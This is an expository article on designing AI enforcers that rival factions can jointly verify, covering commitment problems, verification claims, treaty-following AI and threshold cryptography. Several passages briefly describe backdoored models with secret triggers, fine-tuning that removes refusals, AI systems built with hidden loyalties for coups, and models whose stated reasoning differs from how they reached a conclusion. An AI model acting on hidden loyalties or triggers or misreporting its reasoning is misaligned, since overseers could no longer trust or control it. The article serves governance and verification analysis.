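# Technical requirements for AI enforcers that rival factions can jointly verify

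## What an AI enforcer is and why rivals would want one

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the parties to an agreement authorize to apply it. It might release or block payments, countersign military orders, or rule on whether an act broke the terms. The parties could be branches of one government, former enemies in a civil war, or nuclear-armed states. Because they distrust one another, each wants its own proof that the system will follow the agreed rules (the charter) and will not secretly favour someone else. The idea is still a proposal and draws on political science and cryptography as much as on AI research.

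An AI enforcer is meant to solve the commitment problem, in which a bargain that every side prefers fails because one side could break its promise later. Suppose a ruler and two regional commanders want to end a civil war. The country earns 100 a month from oil. The ruler offers each commander 25 if both disband their brigades, and all three prefer that split to more fighting. But once the brigades disband, nothing stops the ruler from keeping the whole 100. The commanders foresee this, so they keep their brigades and the war continues. Better information would not save the deal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a result by the political scientist Robert Powell that when power is about to shift, bargaining can collapse into conflict even between parties with complete information.

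### What makes a promise credible

Dictatorships are useful for studying the problem because no independent court has authority over the ruler. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) set two conditions for a deal to count as sharing power. The ruler must share the spoils, and he must also give up enough power that breaking the deal would harm him. Saudi Arabia's public-sector jobs meet only the first condition. Citizens get good salaries in return for staying out of politics, but they gain no means of punishing a ruler who stops paying.

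A ruler can give himself a reason to keep his promises by strengthening institutions, including third-party enforcers such as courts, or by letting his rivals keep their guns. Courts sometimes constrain even authoritarian governments. The one-party states of the American South, for example, faced prohibitive consequences if they disobeyed the Supreme Court's 1944 ruling against whites-only primaries. But where institutions are weak, a ruler can break a promise to respect them as easily as the promise they were supposed to enforce. Sudan's military promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but it still ruled in 2022. Letting rivals stay armed is more dependable but also more dangerous. The Kurdish militia in Iraq gave Baghdad a strong reason not to go back on regional autonomy, but when wars with the United States weakened the central government, the Kurds already had the army and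 administration for de facto secession. An AI enforcer appeals to people who dislike both options. It would be a third party whose strength did not depend on the ruler's goodwill and which no rival could turn against him.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows that even an absolute ruler gains from a threat against himself. In his model, a leader holds an island that yields income R a year. Challengers arrive at random, on average λ a year, and the leader defeats each with probability p, which rises with the number of captains, n, who fight for him. Each battle costs a captain c. A captain fights only if his expected later pay covers that cost, which requires a wage of at least c(δ + λ)/p a year, where δ is the rate at which people discount future income. The leader's position is then worth his annual income after wages,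 divided by (δ + λ − λp). The problem is that after a victory he could stop paying some captains and hope to win the next battle without them.

A numerical example shows the problem. Suppose R = 100, a challenger arrives every five years on average (λ = 0.2), δ = 0.05, c = 10, each rival brings seven captains, and the leader's chance of winning equals his share of all the captains fighting. With seven captains of his own, his chance is one half, each captain needs 5 a year, and the leader's position is worth 65/0.15, or about 433. If he secretly stops paying three of them, his chance against the next challenger drops to 4 in 11, but he saves 15 a year and his position is worth about 451, so he would cheat. The captains can work this out too, and they will not all sign up at that wage. Now suppose the captains belong to a court, where each learns how the leader treats the others and he loses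 the trust of all of them if he cheats one. After cheating, he could only enjoy the island's income until the next challenger arrived, which is worth 100/0.25 = 400. That is less than 433, so he does better to pay everyone. Myerson shows more generally that an absolute leader would always gain from being able to commit to more captains than he can credibly keep.

Myerson's court needs no army of its own because a breach against one captain becomes known to all the captains, and all of them can act on it. An AI enforcer has to be designed so that every faction likewise learns of a breach against any one of them and can act on it.

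Two armed states have no shared court, and each may doubt that the other would obey one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing about American policy, argue that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to keep partners from enforcing them, and they expect the same with AI rules. A government that believes this, fairly or not, will not sign an agreement backed only by a promise. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it gained a decisive lead through AI. A sacrifice made up front proves little, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a peaceful one from calming its intended victims until it is ready to attack. Concern for its reputation restrains the leading state only if other states can still punish it afterwards. The people in charge also change, and their aims may change too. A "foreclosure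 guarantee" would work in principle, because it removes the option of attacking, for example by building AI systems that would not assist an attack even if their operators asked for it.

### AI as the missing enforcer

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) present the general version of this idea in *AGI and Lock-in*. Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. Parties with conflicting values could therefore agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems that embody it, and give those systems the military means to enforce it. Finnveden et al. have in mind the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that commitment problems are one of three reasons rational parties might fight.

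Finnveden and colleagues argue that a machine could be more trustworthy than a human judge because a human always has private wishes, such as survival and status, while developers who knew how to instil goals could train a system to pursue only one. Testers could also put the system through large numbers of simulated crises, and might be able to read its internal computations. All this depends on solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. They say that nobody has solved it, though they suspect that enough time and effort would produce an adequate solution.

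*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a more detailed procedure. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. It gives the AGI the means to do so, either directly or through police and military machines that obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the original to check versions that have since learned new things. Two countries could make a binding treaty in much the same way if they could also verifiably agree that all military and law-enforcement AIs and robots in both countries follow the treaty. Forethought thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

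Rivals could also gather kinds of evidence about an AI enforcer that nobody can gather about a human official. They could train the next enforcer together, inspect the internals of each other's systems, and keep the finished system in joint custody so neither side could alter it alone. Such commitments can also be smaller than a world settlement. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a person who chooses an AI whose rules limit what it may do on her behalf. If the other party can see those limits, her cooperation is credible even if nobody can observe what she really wants.

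### How good the proof has to be

Optimists about these schemes think a deal only has to be better than the alternative, which may be very bad, even if the deal isn't certain to hold. Suppose a settlement is worth 50 to a faction if everybody keeps it, continued conflict is worth 30, and betrayal would leave the faction with nothing. The faction should sign if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 40 per cent. Patell and Guest similarly argue that partial reassurance could be enough to keep a rival from attacking first, because the rival may doubt that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy anybody. The rival may also expect to catch up.

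If betrayal means destruction, valued at minus 500, the same faction should sign only if the chance of betrayal is below about 3.6 per cent. Much of the dispute is about this figure, and the more power an enforcer holds, the worse it is for a faction to get it wrong.

Fast technical change makes matters harder, because a penalty that is heavy today may be trivial to a state whose economy AI has multiplied. The terms must also survive new generations of AI, so the first system must not help build a successor that ignores them. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult. Fast change also gives a side that is falling behind good reason to settle while it still has something to trade, but the same side has reason to strike early, and it is far from clear which reason would prove stronger.

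Every tool for checking an enforcer is itself hardware or software that somebody built, so a suspicious faction will want to check that too. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Russia or China could not buy a copy of Windows and find every exploitable flaw in it. An AI model can also have a backdoor, meaning that someone has trained it to behave normally until it meets a secret trigger. Shulman suggests a partial remedy. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so a weaker party's AI might learn a lot by cross-examining a stronger party's AI, even without trusting it. This shortens the chain of checks, but a faction still has to stop somewhere, most plausibly at equipment it made itself.

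A working enforcer could also be a disaster for everyone who did not sign the charter. Myerson's ruler has to treat his captains well because he cannot fight without them, and this dependence is one of the oldest commitment devices. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove it. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him alone, or have AI systems built with secret loyalties that tests fail to reveal, and then hold power indefinitely. A small group that seized power could use an incorruptible enforcer to divide the proceeds among its members and make the arrangement permanent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a partial answer, making an institution stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic votes, but the factions would have to want that when they write the charter. Leskelä's *Commitment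 ability in multipolar AI scenarios* also points out that a party that can bind itself to keep a promise can bind itself to carry out a threat.

### Weights, hashes, signatures and encryption

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. In a language model, the program turns a text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Training sets the weights. A computer starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later training adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of answers the developers want.

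Any tendency such a model has to follow or betray the charter is spread across its weights, rather than written in code that a lawyer could read. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Patell and Guest note that this is a cheap way to remove the refusals that developers have put in.

The factions therefore need to know that the weights in use are the ones they examined. They can check this with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing a single digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different result. If the ruler and both commanders each compute the hash on their own computers and get the same answer, they hold the same file. A match doesn't show that the file is safe, because a backdoor in the original would also be in every copy.

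A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a secret key, in effect a very large random number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key and the file's hash to compute a code that anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the secret key can produce. Once all three factions have signed the hash of the approved weights, their engineers can build a machine that loads no file without three valid signatures. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can restore it, so a thief who copies the encrypted weights can't read them without the key. An enforcer needs both, since signatures don't prevent theft and encryption alone doesn't show who approved the file.

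### Three designs

The factions could share a single enforcer. In the civil-war example, one machine in a guarded building would control the oil account and pay out 50, 25 and 25 each month. Leskelä describes a related system, an arbitrator that several parties of similar ability build together, so that each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. Such an arbitrator could punish breaches or only certify whether a party means to keep its word, and Leskelä expects the certifying kind to be easier to accept. But it would be expensive, and it might be unable to read the parties' intentions. Biologists still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, even though they have its complete wiring diagram. A single machine is also vulnerable to attack, because anyone who stormed the building could seize the enforcer or at least stop it.

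Alternatively, each faction could run its own copy of the same enforcer on its own equipment, and money would move only when the copies agreed. This fits how rivals have behaved. Using a dataset of treaty inspection regimes, Uppsala University (2026) reports that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never found a chip design both could trust in decades of arms-control talks, though each felt safe enough with its own domestic chips.

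Giving each faction a copy of the enforcer creates other problems. Each faction can privately search the weights for inputs that fool the enforcer. A faction with a lead in AI may refuse to share its weights because, as Shulman says, they are much of its bargaining power. The factions must also decide what happens when the copies disagree. If there are two factions, a mismatch blocks the payment, which benefits the side that already has the money. A majority rule among three factions lets two of them tamper with their copies and rob the third.

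In the remaining design, each side keeps its own AI agents instead of sharing a machine, and binds them to a common text. *Treaty-Following AI*, for example, proposes agents that carry out their principals' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Forethought's two-country treaty is also of this type. Governments might find this design the easiest to accept, since nobody hands over an army or a bank account, but it requires far more proof than a shared machine does. Patell and Guest divide the proof into two claims: the AI systems the rival knows about lack the ability or the tendency to break the terms, and there are no powerful systems the rival doesn't know about. To establish the second claim, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the other country.

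## Turning the agreement into claims each side can check

Suppose the ruler and the two commanders have accepted an enforcer and are writing its charter. Call the ruler's government faction A and the commanders' movements factions B and C. After negotiation, A gets 40 per cent of the revenue, and B and C get 30 per cent each. No one may dismiss a commander unless two of the three factions consent. Emergency powers lapse after 30 days unless two factions renew them. The enforcer applies these rules to about 100,000 payments and military orders a day, which is more than one a second and too many for any committee to read. None is valid without the enforcer's digital signature.

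"Everyone will obey the charter" is too vague for C to check. C can check narrower statements, and the way to find them is to follow one payment of 30 that the enforcer owes C and ask what could go wrong with it. Somebody could swap the model for a different one, or retrain the agreed one. The model could misread the rule, or read it correctly and still resolve every doubt in A's favour. A false sales report could make 30 look like 20. Or A could sell the oil somewhere the enforcer never sees. For C to be safe, six claims have to hold:

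- The agreed model is the one running.
- No one can alter it alone.
- Its rulings follow the text of the charter.
- It favours no one.
- Its evidence is genuine.
- No one can bypass it.

Narrow claims also let the factions keep secrets. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, recommends that the parties open only a short list of claims to outside checks and withhold the rest, including model weights and training data. Likewise, B could prove that it received exactly its share without showing anyone its payroll.

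### Who might cheat, and with what

C should assume that A and B are working together, that they know the whole design, and that they can bribe or threaten any single employee. A should assume the same about B and C.

If the machine is housed in the capital, A controls the building, the electricity and the technicians. A could load a lightly retrained copy of the model, or run the real one only when inspectors visit. It could also leave the weights alone and change the standing instructions that the model reads before each case. C would therefore want a statement, signed by the hardware, that gives the hashes of the weights, the program and the instructions. The statement should include a random number that C picked a moment earlier, so that A can't reuse an old one. This assumes that A cannot extract the signing key from the chip, which C would also have to check.

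The people who maintain the system are the most likely to alter it, since somebody must be able to fix faults. C would want the keys divided so that no faction could change the enforcer alone, even with everything it could plausibly steal. Changing the enforcer should also be at least as hard as changing the charter. If B and C could install a new version without A, they could split the revenue 0/50/50, which they have no power to do under the charter.

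A faction can also manipulate the model's input without tampering with the machine, because whoever files a request chooses its wording and the attached documents. C would want a record of every ruling and the exact input the model received, so that C can rerun the case on its own computer.

An enforcer's rulings can each follow the charter and still be unfair as a whole. Suppose the charter would support either answer to 50 requests a day, and the enforcer decides all 50 in favor of faction A. The faction whose engineers trained the model could most easily build in such a preference, which might appear only in a crisis. The most suspicious faction would want to take part in every step of training and then confirm from the weights that the model has no such preference. Nobody can yet reliably confirm this from the weights, so the factions would have to rely on joint training and on tests,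 such as submitting the same case twice with the factions' names swapped.

The enforcer's only information about an oil terminal is the numbers that a meter or an official sends. If A runs the terminals, B the border posts and C the provincial land registries, each faction controls data that determines how much money the others get. For an oil sale, C would want at least two records that A doesn't control, such as the buyer's bank receipt and the reading from a loading meter whose signing key B holds.

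To bypass the enforcer, a faction needs only its own income or its own soldiers. A could sell oil by the lorryload for cash, or an officer could obey orders given by telephone. C would need to verify that the central bank and the armouries reject any instruction without the enforcer's signature, and also that there is no second bank. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which concerns monitoring the traffic in and out of AI data centres, separates the goals of correctness, compliance and comprehensiveness. The enforcer could meet the first two, with accurate records and every recorded payment obeying the charter, while A robbed C through unrecorded payments.

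A faction could lie about whether a check has passed. For example, C could declare itself unsatisfied every time a payment to A fell due. The factions should therefore agree beforehand what counts as a pass, and prefer checks that give the same result whoever runs them.

Instead of offering proof, A could accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, which scholars of international relations call tying hands. Patell and Guest argue that this reassures a rival only if the penalty exceeds what even an aggressive party would expect to gain by cheating. Suppose oil revenue is 100 a month and A deposits 500 with a foreign bank, which will give the money to B and C if A seizes the oil account. Seizing it would bring A an extra 60 a month, so A's gains would exceed the deposit after a little over eight months. If oil revenue grows fivefold, they would exceed it in less than two. Reputation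 is even less reliable. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country gained by it. The claims should therefore concern what A is unable to do, with deposits and reputation as backups.

### Kernel and context

Each of these proofs has two parts. The kernel is the mechanism a faction inspects, such as the program that checks a signature. The context is whatever has to be true outside the mechanism for its result to mean anything, for instance that the key still belongs to B.

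Both parts can fail. In 2016 attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund whose rules were a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $50 million. That was a failure of the kernel, and a careful check of the code might have prevented it. In 2022 TerraUSD, a cryptocurrency meant to stay worth one dollar, collapsed together with its sister currency, and holders lost about $45 billion. The code ran as written, but the design depended on people continuing to believe in the sister currency, and reading the code could not have shown whether they would.

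The factions can make a kernel very reliable because it is small enough to examine line by line. They can also build it more than once. Even proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to check proofs, contain errors. Tristan Stérin, with the help of an AI model, found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of a false statement. Another, Lean, lets users check a proof with several independently written kernels, so the same bug is unlikely to affect them all. A, B and C could likewise each write a program that verifies the enforcer's signatures, and have the bank refuse any payment on which the programs disagree.

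A determined cheat would usually target the context. For the revenue split, the kernel is a few lines of arithmetic, and the context is the assumption that the sum entered is all of the state's revenue. If A's oil company sells at half price to a firm owned by the ruler's cousin, the kernel still divides the sum correctly, but B and C lose half their share of the oil money. One remedy is to move some of the context into the kernel. The charter could require A to sell oil by open auction, and the enforcer could then check the price against the bids.

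It also matters whether a check prevents a violation or only detects it. The bank won't pay from the oil account without the enforcer's signature, so that check prevents unauthorized payments. For military orders, the signature mainly helps detect violations. If A's brigade marches without a countersignature, B learns of it when the brigade is already on the road, and the information is useful only if B can still respond.

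### Rules for code and rules for judgement

Ordinary code can apply the revenue clause. The program multiplies the revenue by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and rounds each share down to a whole cent. That can leave one or two cents over, so the charter has to specify who gets them. Any engineer can read the program, and it gives the same result on every computer. Code can also check whether a dismissal has two valid signatures and whether 30 days have passed, provided that the charter specifies which clock to use.

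But all three clauses leave cases that code can't settle. Is money from a foreign loan revenue? If A posts a commander to a desk in the capital with no troops under him, has A dismissed him? When an emergency lapses on day 30, may A declare a new one on day 31 for the same reasons? "Emergency" is the hardest term to define, since it could arguably cover a flood, a bank run, a general strike or a rumour of a coup.

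The factions could replace the word "emergency" with measurements, such as a river above a certain height at two gauges. Code can apply that rule, but it would miss an unanticipated cyberattack, and a faction that controls a gauge could manufacture an emergency. Legal scholars and AI researchers both accept that no one can write a contract covering every contingency. The factions could also vote instead of defining the term, as the charter already has them do after the first 30 days, when a renewal requires two signatures but no definition of an emergency. Voting limits the harm from a bad judgement, but on the first day, when a commander may have hours to act, someone still has to judge whether there is an emergency.

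So the enforcer should combine a small program for routine requests with a model for the rest. If the program settles 99.9 per cent of the 100,000 daily requests, the model handles the other 100.

### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi (2025), examines how a model could apply rules that need interpretation. Each agent in the paper serves one state, while the enforcer serves all the factions, but both face the same problem of interpreting the text. The agents follow an "AI-guiding treaty", which is a treaty in roughly the usual form together with any institutions that support it. An agent is not a party to the treaty and has no legal duty under it, but its developers train it to treat the text as a limit on which goals it accepts and how it pursues them.

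In one version, the model reasons in writing before each act. Suppose A asks for emergency powers because of a strike at the main port. The model looks for anything in the request that might conflict with the charter, finds the emergency clause, and sets out its plausible readings. If the text doesn't settle the matter, the model consults other law or earlier rulings and ranks the readings by how well they hold up. It then estimates how likely it is that granting the request would breach the charter, compares that with the level of legal risk the charter allows, and signs or refuses. Full legal research on every act would take a lot of computing, so Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents save it for doubtful cases and reuse reasoning from similar ones. With 100 doubtful cases a day, the enforcer could do full research on each.

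An agent working for A might reason that the charter does not bind it, because it never signed and is not an official of A. The charter should close this loophole by naming the enforcer and any AI system that acts for a faction.

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe two routes to interpretation. In one, agents use international lawyers' default rules, set out in Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, or the result is absurd, the interpreter can turn to the records of the negotiation. Factions inside one country aren't states, so the Convention wouldn't apply to their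 charter automatically, but they could write its rules into the charter.

The default rules are backed by decades of case law, but they also open the model to manipulation, because the parties' practice counts as evidence and a party can fake it. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites publishing as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, apparently so that language models will absorb them. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least a third of the time. In the same way, a faction could flood the record with accounts of how everyone has always understood "emergency". The remedy would be to let the enforcer consult only a closed archive that all three factions have signed.

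Negotiating records are often scattered or secret. The instruction to consider other relevant law could require the model to search a huge amount of material for each case, although it could search one body of law at a time and stop when it finds an answer. The hardest objection concerns partiality. A clause may have several legally respectable readings, and government lawyers routinely choose the one that suits their government. A state may not want an agent that refuses to do this. If each side has its own agent, some difference between their readings may be tolerable. A shared enforcer has no side to favour, so the factions would have to tell it to take the reading a neutral judge would take.

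On the other route, the parties write their own rules of interpretation, which the Convention permits, and set up a tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could also rule on invented emergencies in advance, perhaps 200 in the first month, so that the enforcer starts work with a body of precedent. The objections are political. The tribunal might drift away from what the parties meant, and a party that dislikes the drift might leave. The tribunal would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to control the enforcer. Or a party could disable it, as the United States did to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body by blocking new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal. A charter that lets each faction appoint one judge would therefore need a rule for what happens if a faction declines to appoint anyone.

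Still, the second route looks better for three factions writing a new charter. They have no existing tribunal to displace, and a closed set of precedents is much easier to protect than the whole public record.

### How consistently models read legal texts

Models are fairly good at writing legal arguments. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest for students of international law, the briefs scored average to superior, and a few came close to full marks. The judges found them well organised but weaker in their legal analysis. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, GPT-4o followed precedent and was little affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed. In this it was more like law students than professional judges, which might suit a faction that wants predictable rulings.

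Two findings are more worrying for an enforcer. Small changes in how a user words a question can change a model's answer, so a faction that files many requests could learn which phrasing works. Models also don't always reach their conclusions in the way they describe. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the proper method correctly, but further questioning showed that they had skipped it and searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, which don't count as evidence of what states do. Newer models are better at legal work than the ones in these experiments, but they can also write more convincing justifications for results they reached on other grounds.

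Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore consider a looser standard. The parties could drop the demand that the model reason as a judge would, and test it until they all accept its conclusions. If the factions write 3,000 test cases and the enforcer decides every one acceptably, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar cases is below one in 1,000. At 100 judgement calls a day, that could still mean a bad ruling every ten days. The figure also does not apply to cases unlike the tests, such as one that contains a secret trigger. These risks are tolerable for small payments but not for an order to the army, for which the factions would want a human tribunal on call.

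Translation adds another source of disagreement. If B's region speaks a different language from the capital, each side will want a charter in its own. Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, both versions normally have equal authority and are presumed to mean the same thing. *Treaty-Following AI* leaves open whether several versions would make agents diverge, because each relies on a different text, or make them more consistent, because each can use one text to clarify another. A shared enforcer could check for such differences by deciding each of the day's 100 cases once in every language and passing any mismatch to the tribunal. If the decisions differed in 2 per cent of cases, the tribunal would get two extra cases a day.

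### Oversight, proofs and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) also starts from the need to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check. It discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. It adds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that authorities from both governments would have to help work out which are practical. The three approaches suit different claims about an enforcer.

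Oversight of the enforcer would come from inspectors, auditors, the tribunal, and employees who are free to report what they see. It suits the claims about evidence and bypassing, because an inspector can look for lorries that no meter recorded. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, includes protection for whistleblowers alongside technical mechanisms and warns that self-reporting by developers cannot replace outside oversight. A can threaten the people doing this work, so C would want both its own inspectors and B's at the terminals.

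Proofs are calculations that a faction can check for itself. They suit the claims that the agreed model is running and that its rulings follow the text, at least for clauses that code can apply. In a 2026 Lawfare article, Harack describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is right without revealing the data. A could use these to prove the total of its oil sales without naming its buyers. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, similarly argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. But a proof takes its inputs as given, so if the meter reading is false, the proof will still confirm that the revenue was divided correctly based on that reading.

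Infrastructure means the chips, cables and buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and personnel measures such as whistleblower programmes. The chip features and monitoring devices could help confirm which model is running, make it harder for one faction to alter the enforcer alone, and show whether any AI system in the building was acting outside the enforcer's control. They can't detect an undeclared second building.

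*Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many agreements on AI without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others after heavy investment. That is encouraging for claims about machines and what runs on them. But none of the three approaches can settle whether the enforcer favours anyone, because that depends on what the model would do in situations that haven't happened.

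## Splitting control with threshold keys and two-person rules

The enforcer's machine loads any model with a valid signature, and the bank pays any order with one. Whoever holds the signing key therefore controls the enforcer, and even a neutral holder could be bribed. To avoid having a single holder, the factions can split the key into shares. In a t-of-n threshold scheme, n holders have one share each, and any t of them can use the key together, but no smaller group can.

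### Sharing a secret

Padlocks can enforce a threshold rule on a small scale. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the factions put three padlocks on a cabinet and give each faction the keys to two of them. No faction can open all three locks alone, but any two can together. If six of eleven people must be present, however, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each person needs 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) replaces the locks with a curve and gives each person one point on it.

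A 2-of-3 scheme can hide a key in a straight line, because a line takes two points to fix. Suppose the key is 7 and arithmetic wraps round at 11, like a clock with eleven hours, so that 13 counts as 2. Someone picks a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. A's share is the line's value at x = 1, which is 10. B's is the value at x = 2, which is 13 and so counts as 2, and C's is the value at x = 3, which is 16 and so counts as 5. When A and B pool their shares, they see that the line goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which counts as 3. Subtracting this slope from A's share gives the line's value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7, the key. A 3-of-n scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix.

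B alone learns nothing about the key. A key of 0 with a slope of 1 would have given B the same share, and so would a key of 4 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible keys fits B's share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely. No amount of computing would let B find the key, which is unusual in cryptography. A real scheme works the same way but replaces 11 with a prime number of more than 70 digits.

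The factions can also change the shares without changing the key, by drawing a new line through the same starting point. With a slope of 9, the shares become 5, 3 and 1. A thief who stole A's old share and B's new one would calculate the wrong key, 6. Regular refreshing therefore forces a thief to steal enough shares from the same set, as long as the holders destroy the old ones.

All this assumes that holders report their shares honestly. In *How to Share a Secret with Cheaters*, Tompa and Woll showed that Shamir's scheme is not secure against a holder who lies. Suppose A reports 0 instead of 10. The calculation then gives 9, so B gets the wrong key. A knows that its lie raised the answer by 2, so it can subtract 2 to get the real key. Tompa and Woll propose a small change to the scheme that makes it secure against such cheating.

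### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques with a digital key. Each executive carries a card with a share, and a device that reads any three cards rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The whole key is briefly in the device's memory. If A maintains the device, A can program it to keep a copy and then sign alone without anyone knowing. At 100,000 signatures a day, the enforcer's key would be in memory almost all the time.

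Threshold signatures remove this weakness, because the holders sign with their shares and never combine them. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies one such method, FROST, which builds on the Schnorr signature. In a Schnorr signature, the signer picks a fresh random number k, publishes a disguised version of it, and hashes that version together with the message to get a number c. The main part of the signature is k + c × s, where s is the secret key. Nobody can work out s from this sum without knowing k.

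The formula only adds and multiplies, so several people can each calculate a piece of it. On the eleven-hour clock, the key equals twice A's share minus B's share (2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which counts as 7). Suppose c is 4, A's random number is 3 and B's is 9. A calculates 3 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 83, which counts as 6. B calculates 9 − 4 × 2 = 1. The pieces add up to 7. A single signer with the whole key and a random number of 3 + 9 = 12, which counts as 1, would get 1 + 4 × 7 = 29, which also counts as 7. The bank can't tell whether one person or two produced the signature, and neither A nor B ever saw the key.

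Actual FROST signing takes two rounds of messages. Each signer uses two random numbers, tied to the message and the list of signers, to block a forgery attack on earlier schemes. A coordinator collects the pieces and adds them up, but it knows no secrets and cannot forge a signature even if it is dishonest. Reusing a random number is a more serious danger. If B used 9 again for a message with c = 6, its piece would be 8, and anyone comparing the two pieces could calculate B's share. Each faction therefore needs a source of randomness that it trusts.

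The key can come from a trusted dealer, who would know every share, or from distributed key generation. Connolly and colleagues mention both and leave the choice open. In distributed key generation, each faction draws its own random line. Suppose A draws 2 + 4x, B draws 9 + x and C draws 7 + 9x. Each faction tells every other faction the value of its line at that faction's point, then adds the values it receives to the value of its own line at its own point. A ends up with 10, B with 2 and C with 5. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x. The key is 7, but nobody ever calculated it. In practice the factions also publish disguised versions of their lines, so that a faction that hands out inconsistent values gets caught.

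In FROST, one participant can spoil a signing attempt by sending a bad piece or none. The others can identify whoever sent a bad piece and start again without them, which works under 2-of-3 but not under 3-of-3. The finished signature also looks like one signer's, so the bank can't tell whether A and B approved a payment or B and C did. Factions that want a record of who approved can keep the individual pieces, or have the bank require two ordinary signatures instead.

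### The two-person rule

Nuclear forces split control with a procedure, the two-person rule, under which no one may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step alone. The US Air Force's nuclear safety instruction *AFI 91-104* sets up "no-lone zones" and requires each team member to know the task and be able to detect promptly when the other does something wrong. In missile silos, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, launching takes two keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, calls threshold schemes a natural generalisation of the two-person rule.

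Requiring several people to agree has worked when one of them was willing to refuse. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a case from the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

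Anderson also describes how multiple checks can fail when each checker relies on the others. Five checkers who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in 100,000 only if their checks were independent. In 2007 the US Air Force had five checks on missiles leaving Minot Air Force Base, but six live nuclear warheads were still flown to Louisiana. Some crews skipped their inspection, others didn't look through the glass that would have shown the warheads, and nobody at the control centre checked the numbers the driver phoned in. Splitting a key guarantees that several people take part, but only procedure can make each of them do their own check.

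### How many shares for which decision

Suppose each faction has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing its share, through a fire, a forgotten password or an officer's death. A 3-of-3 key requires all three shares, so its chance of becoming unusable within a year is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent. A 2-of-3 key becomes unusable only if at least two shares are lost, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7 per cent. If one share of a 2-of-3 key is lost, the other two factions can issue new shares. Losing any share of a 3-of-3 key makes it permanently unusable, and the chance of this happening within ten years is 79 per cent.

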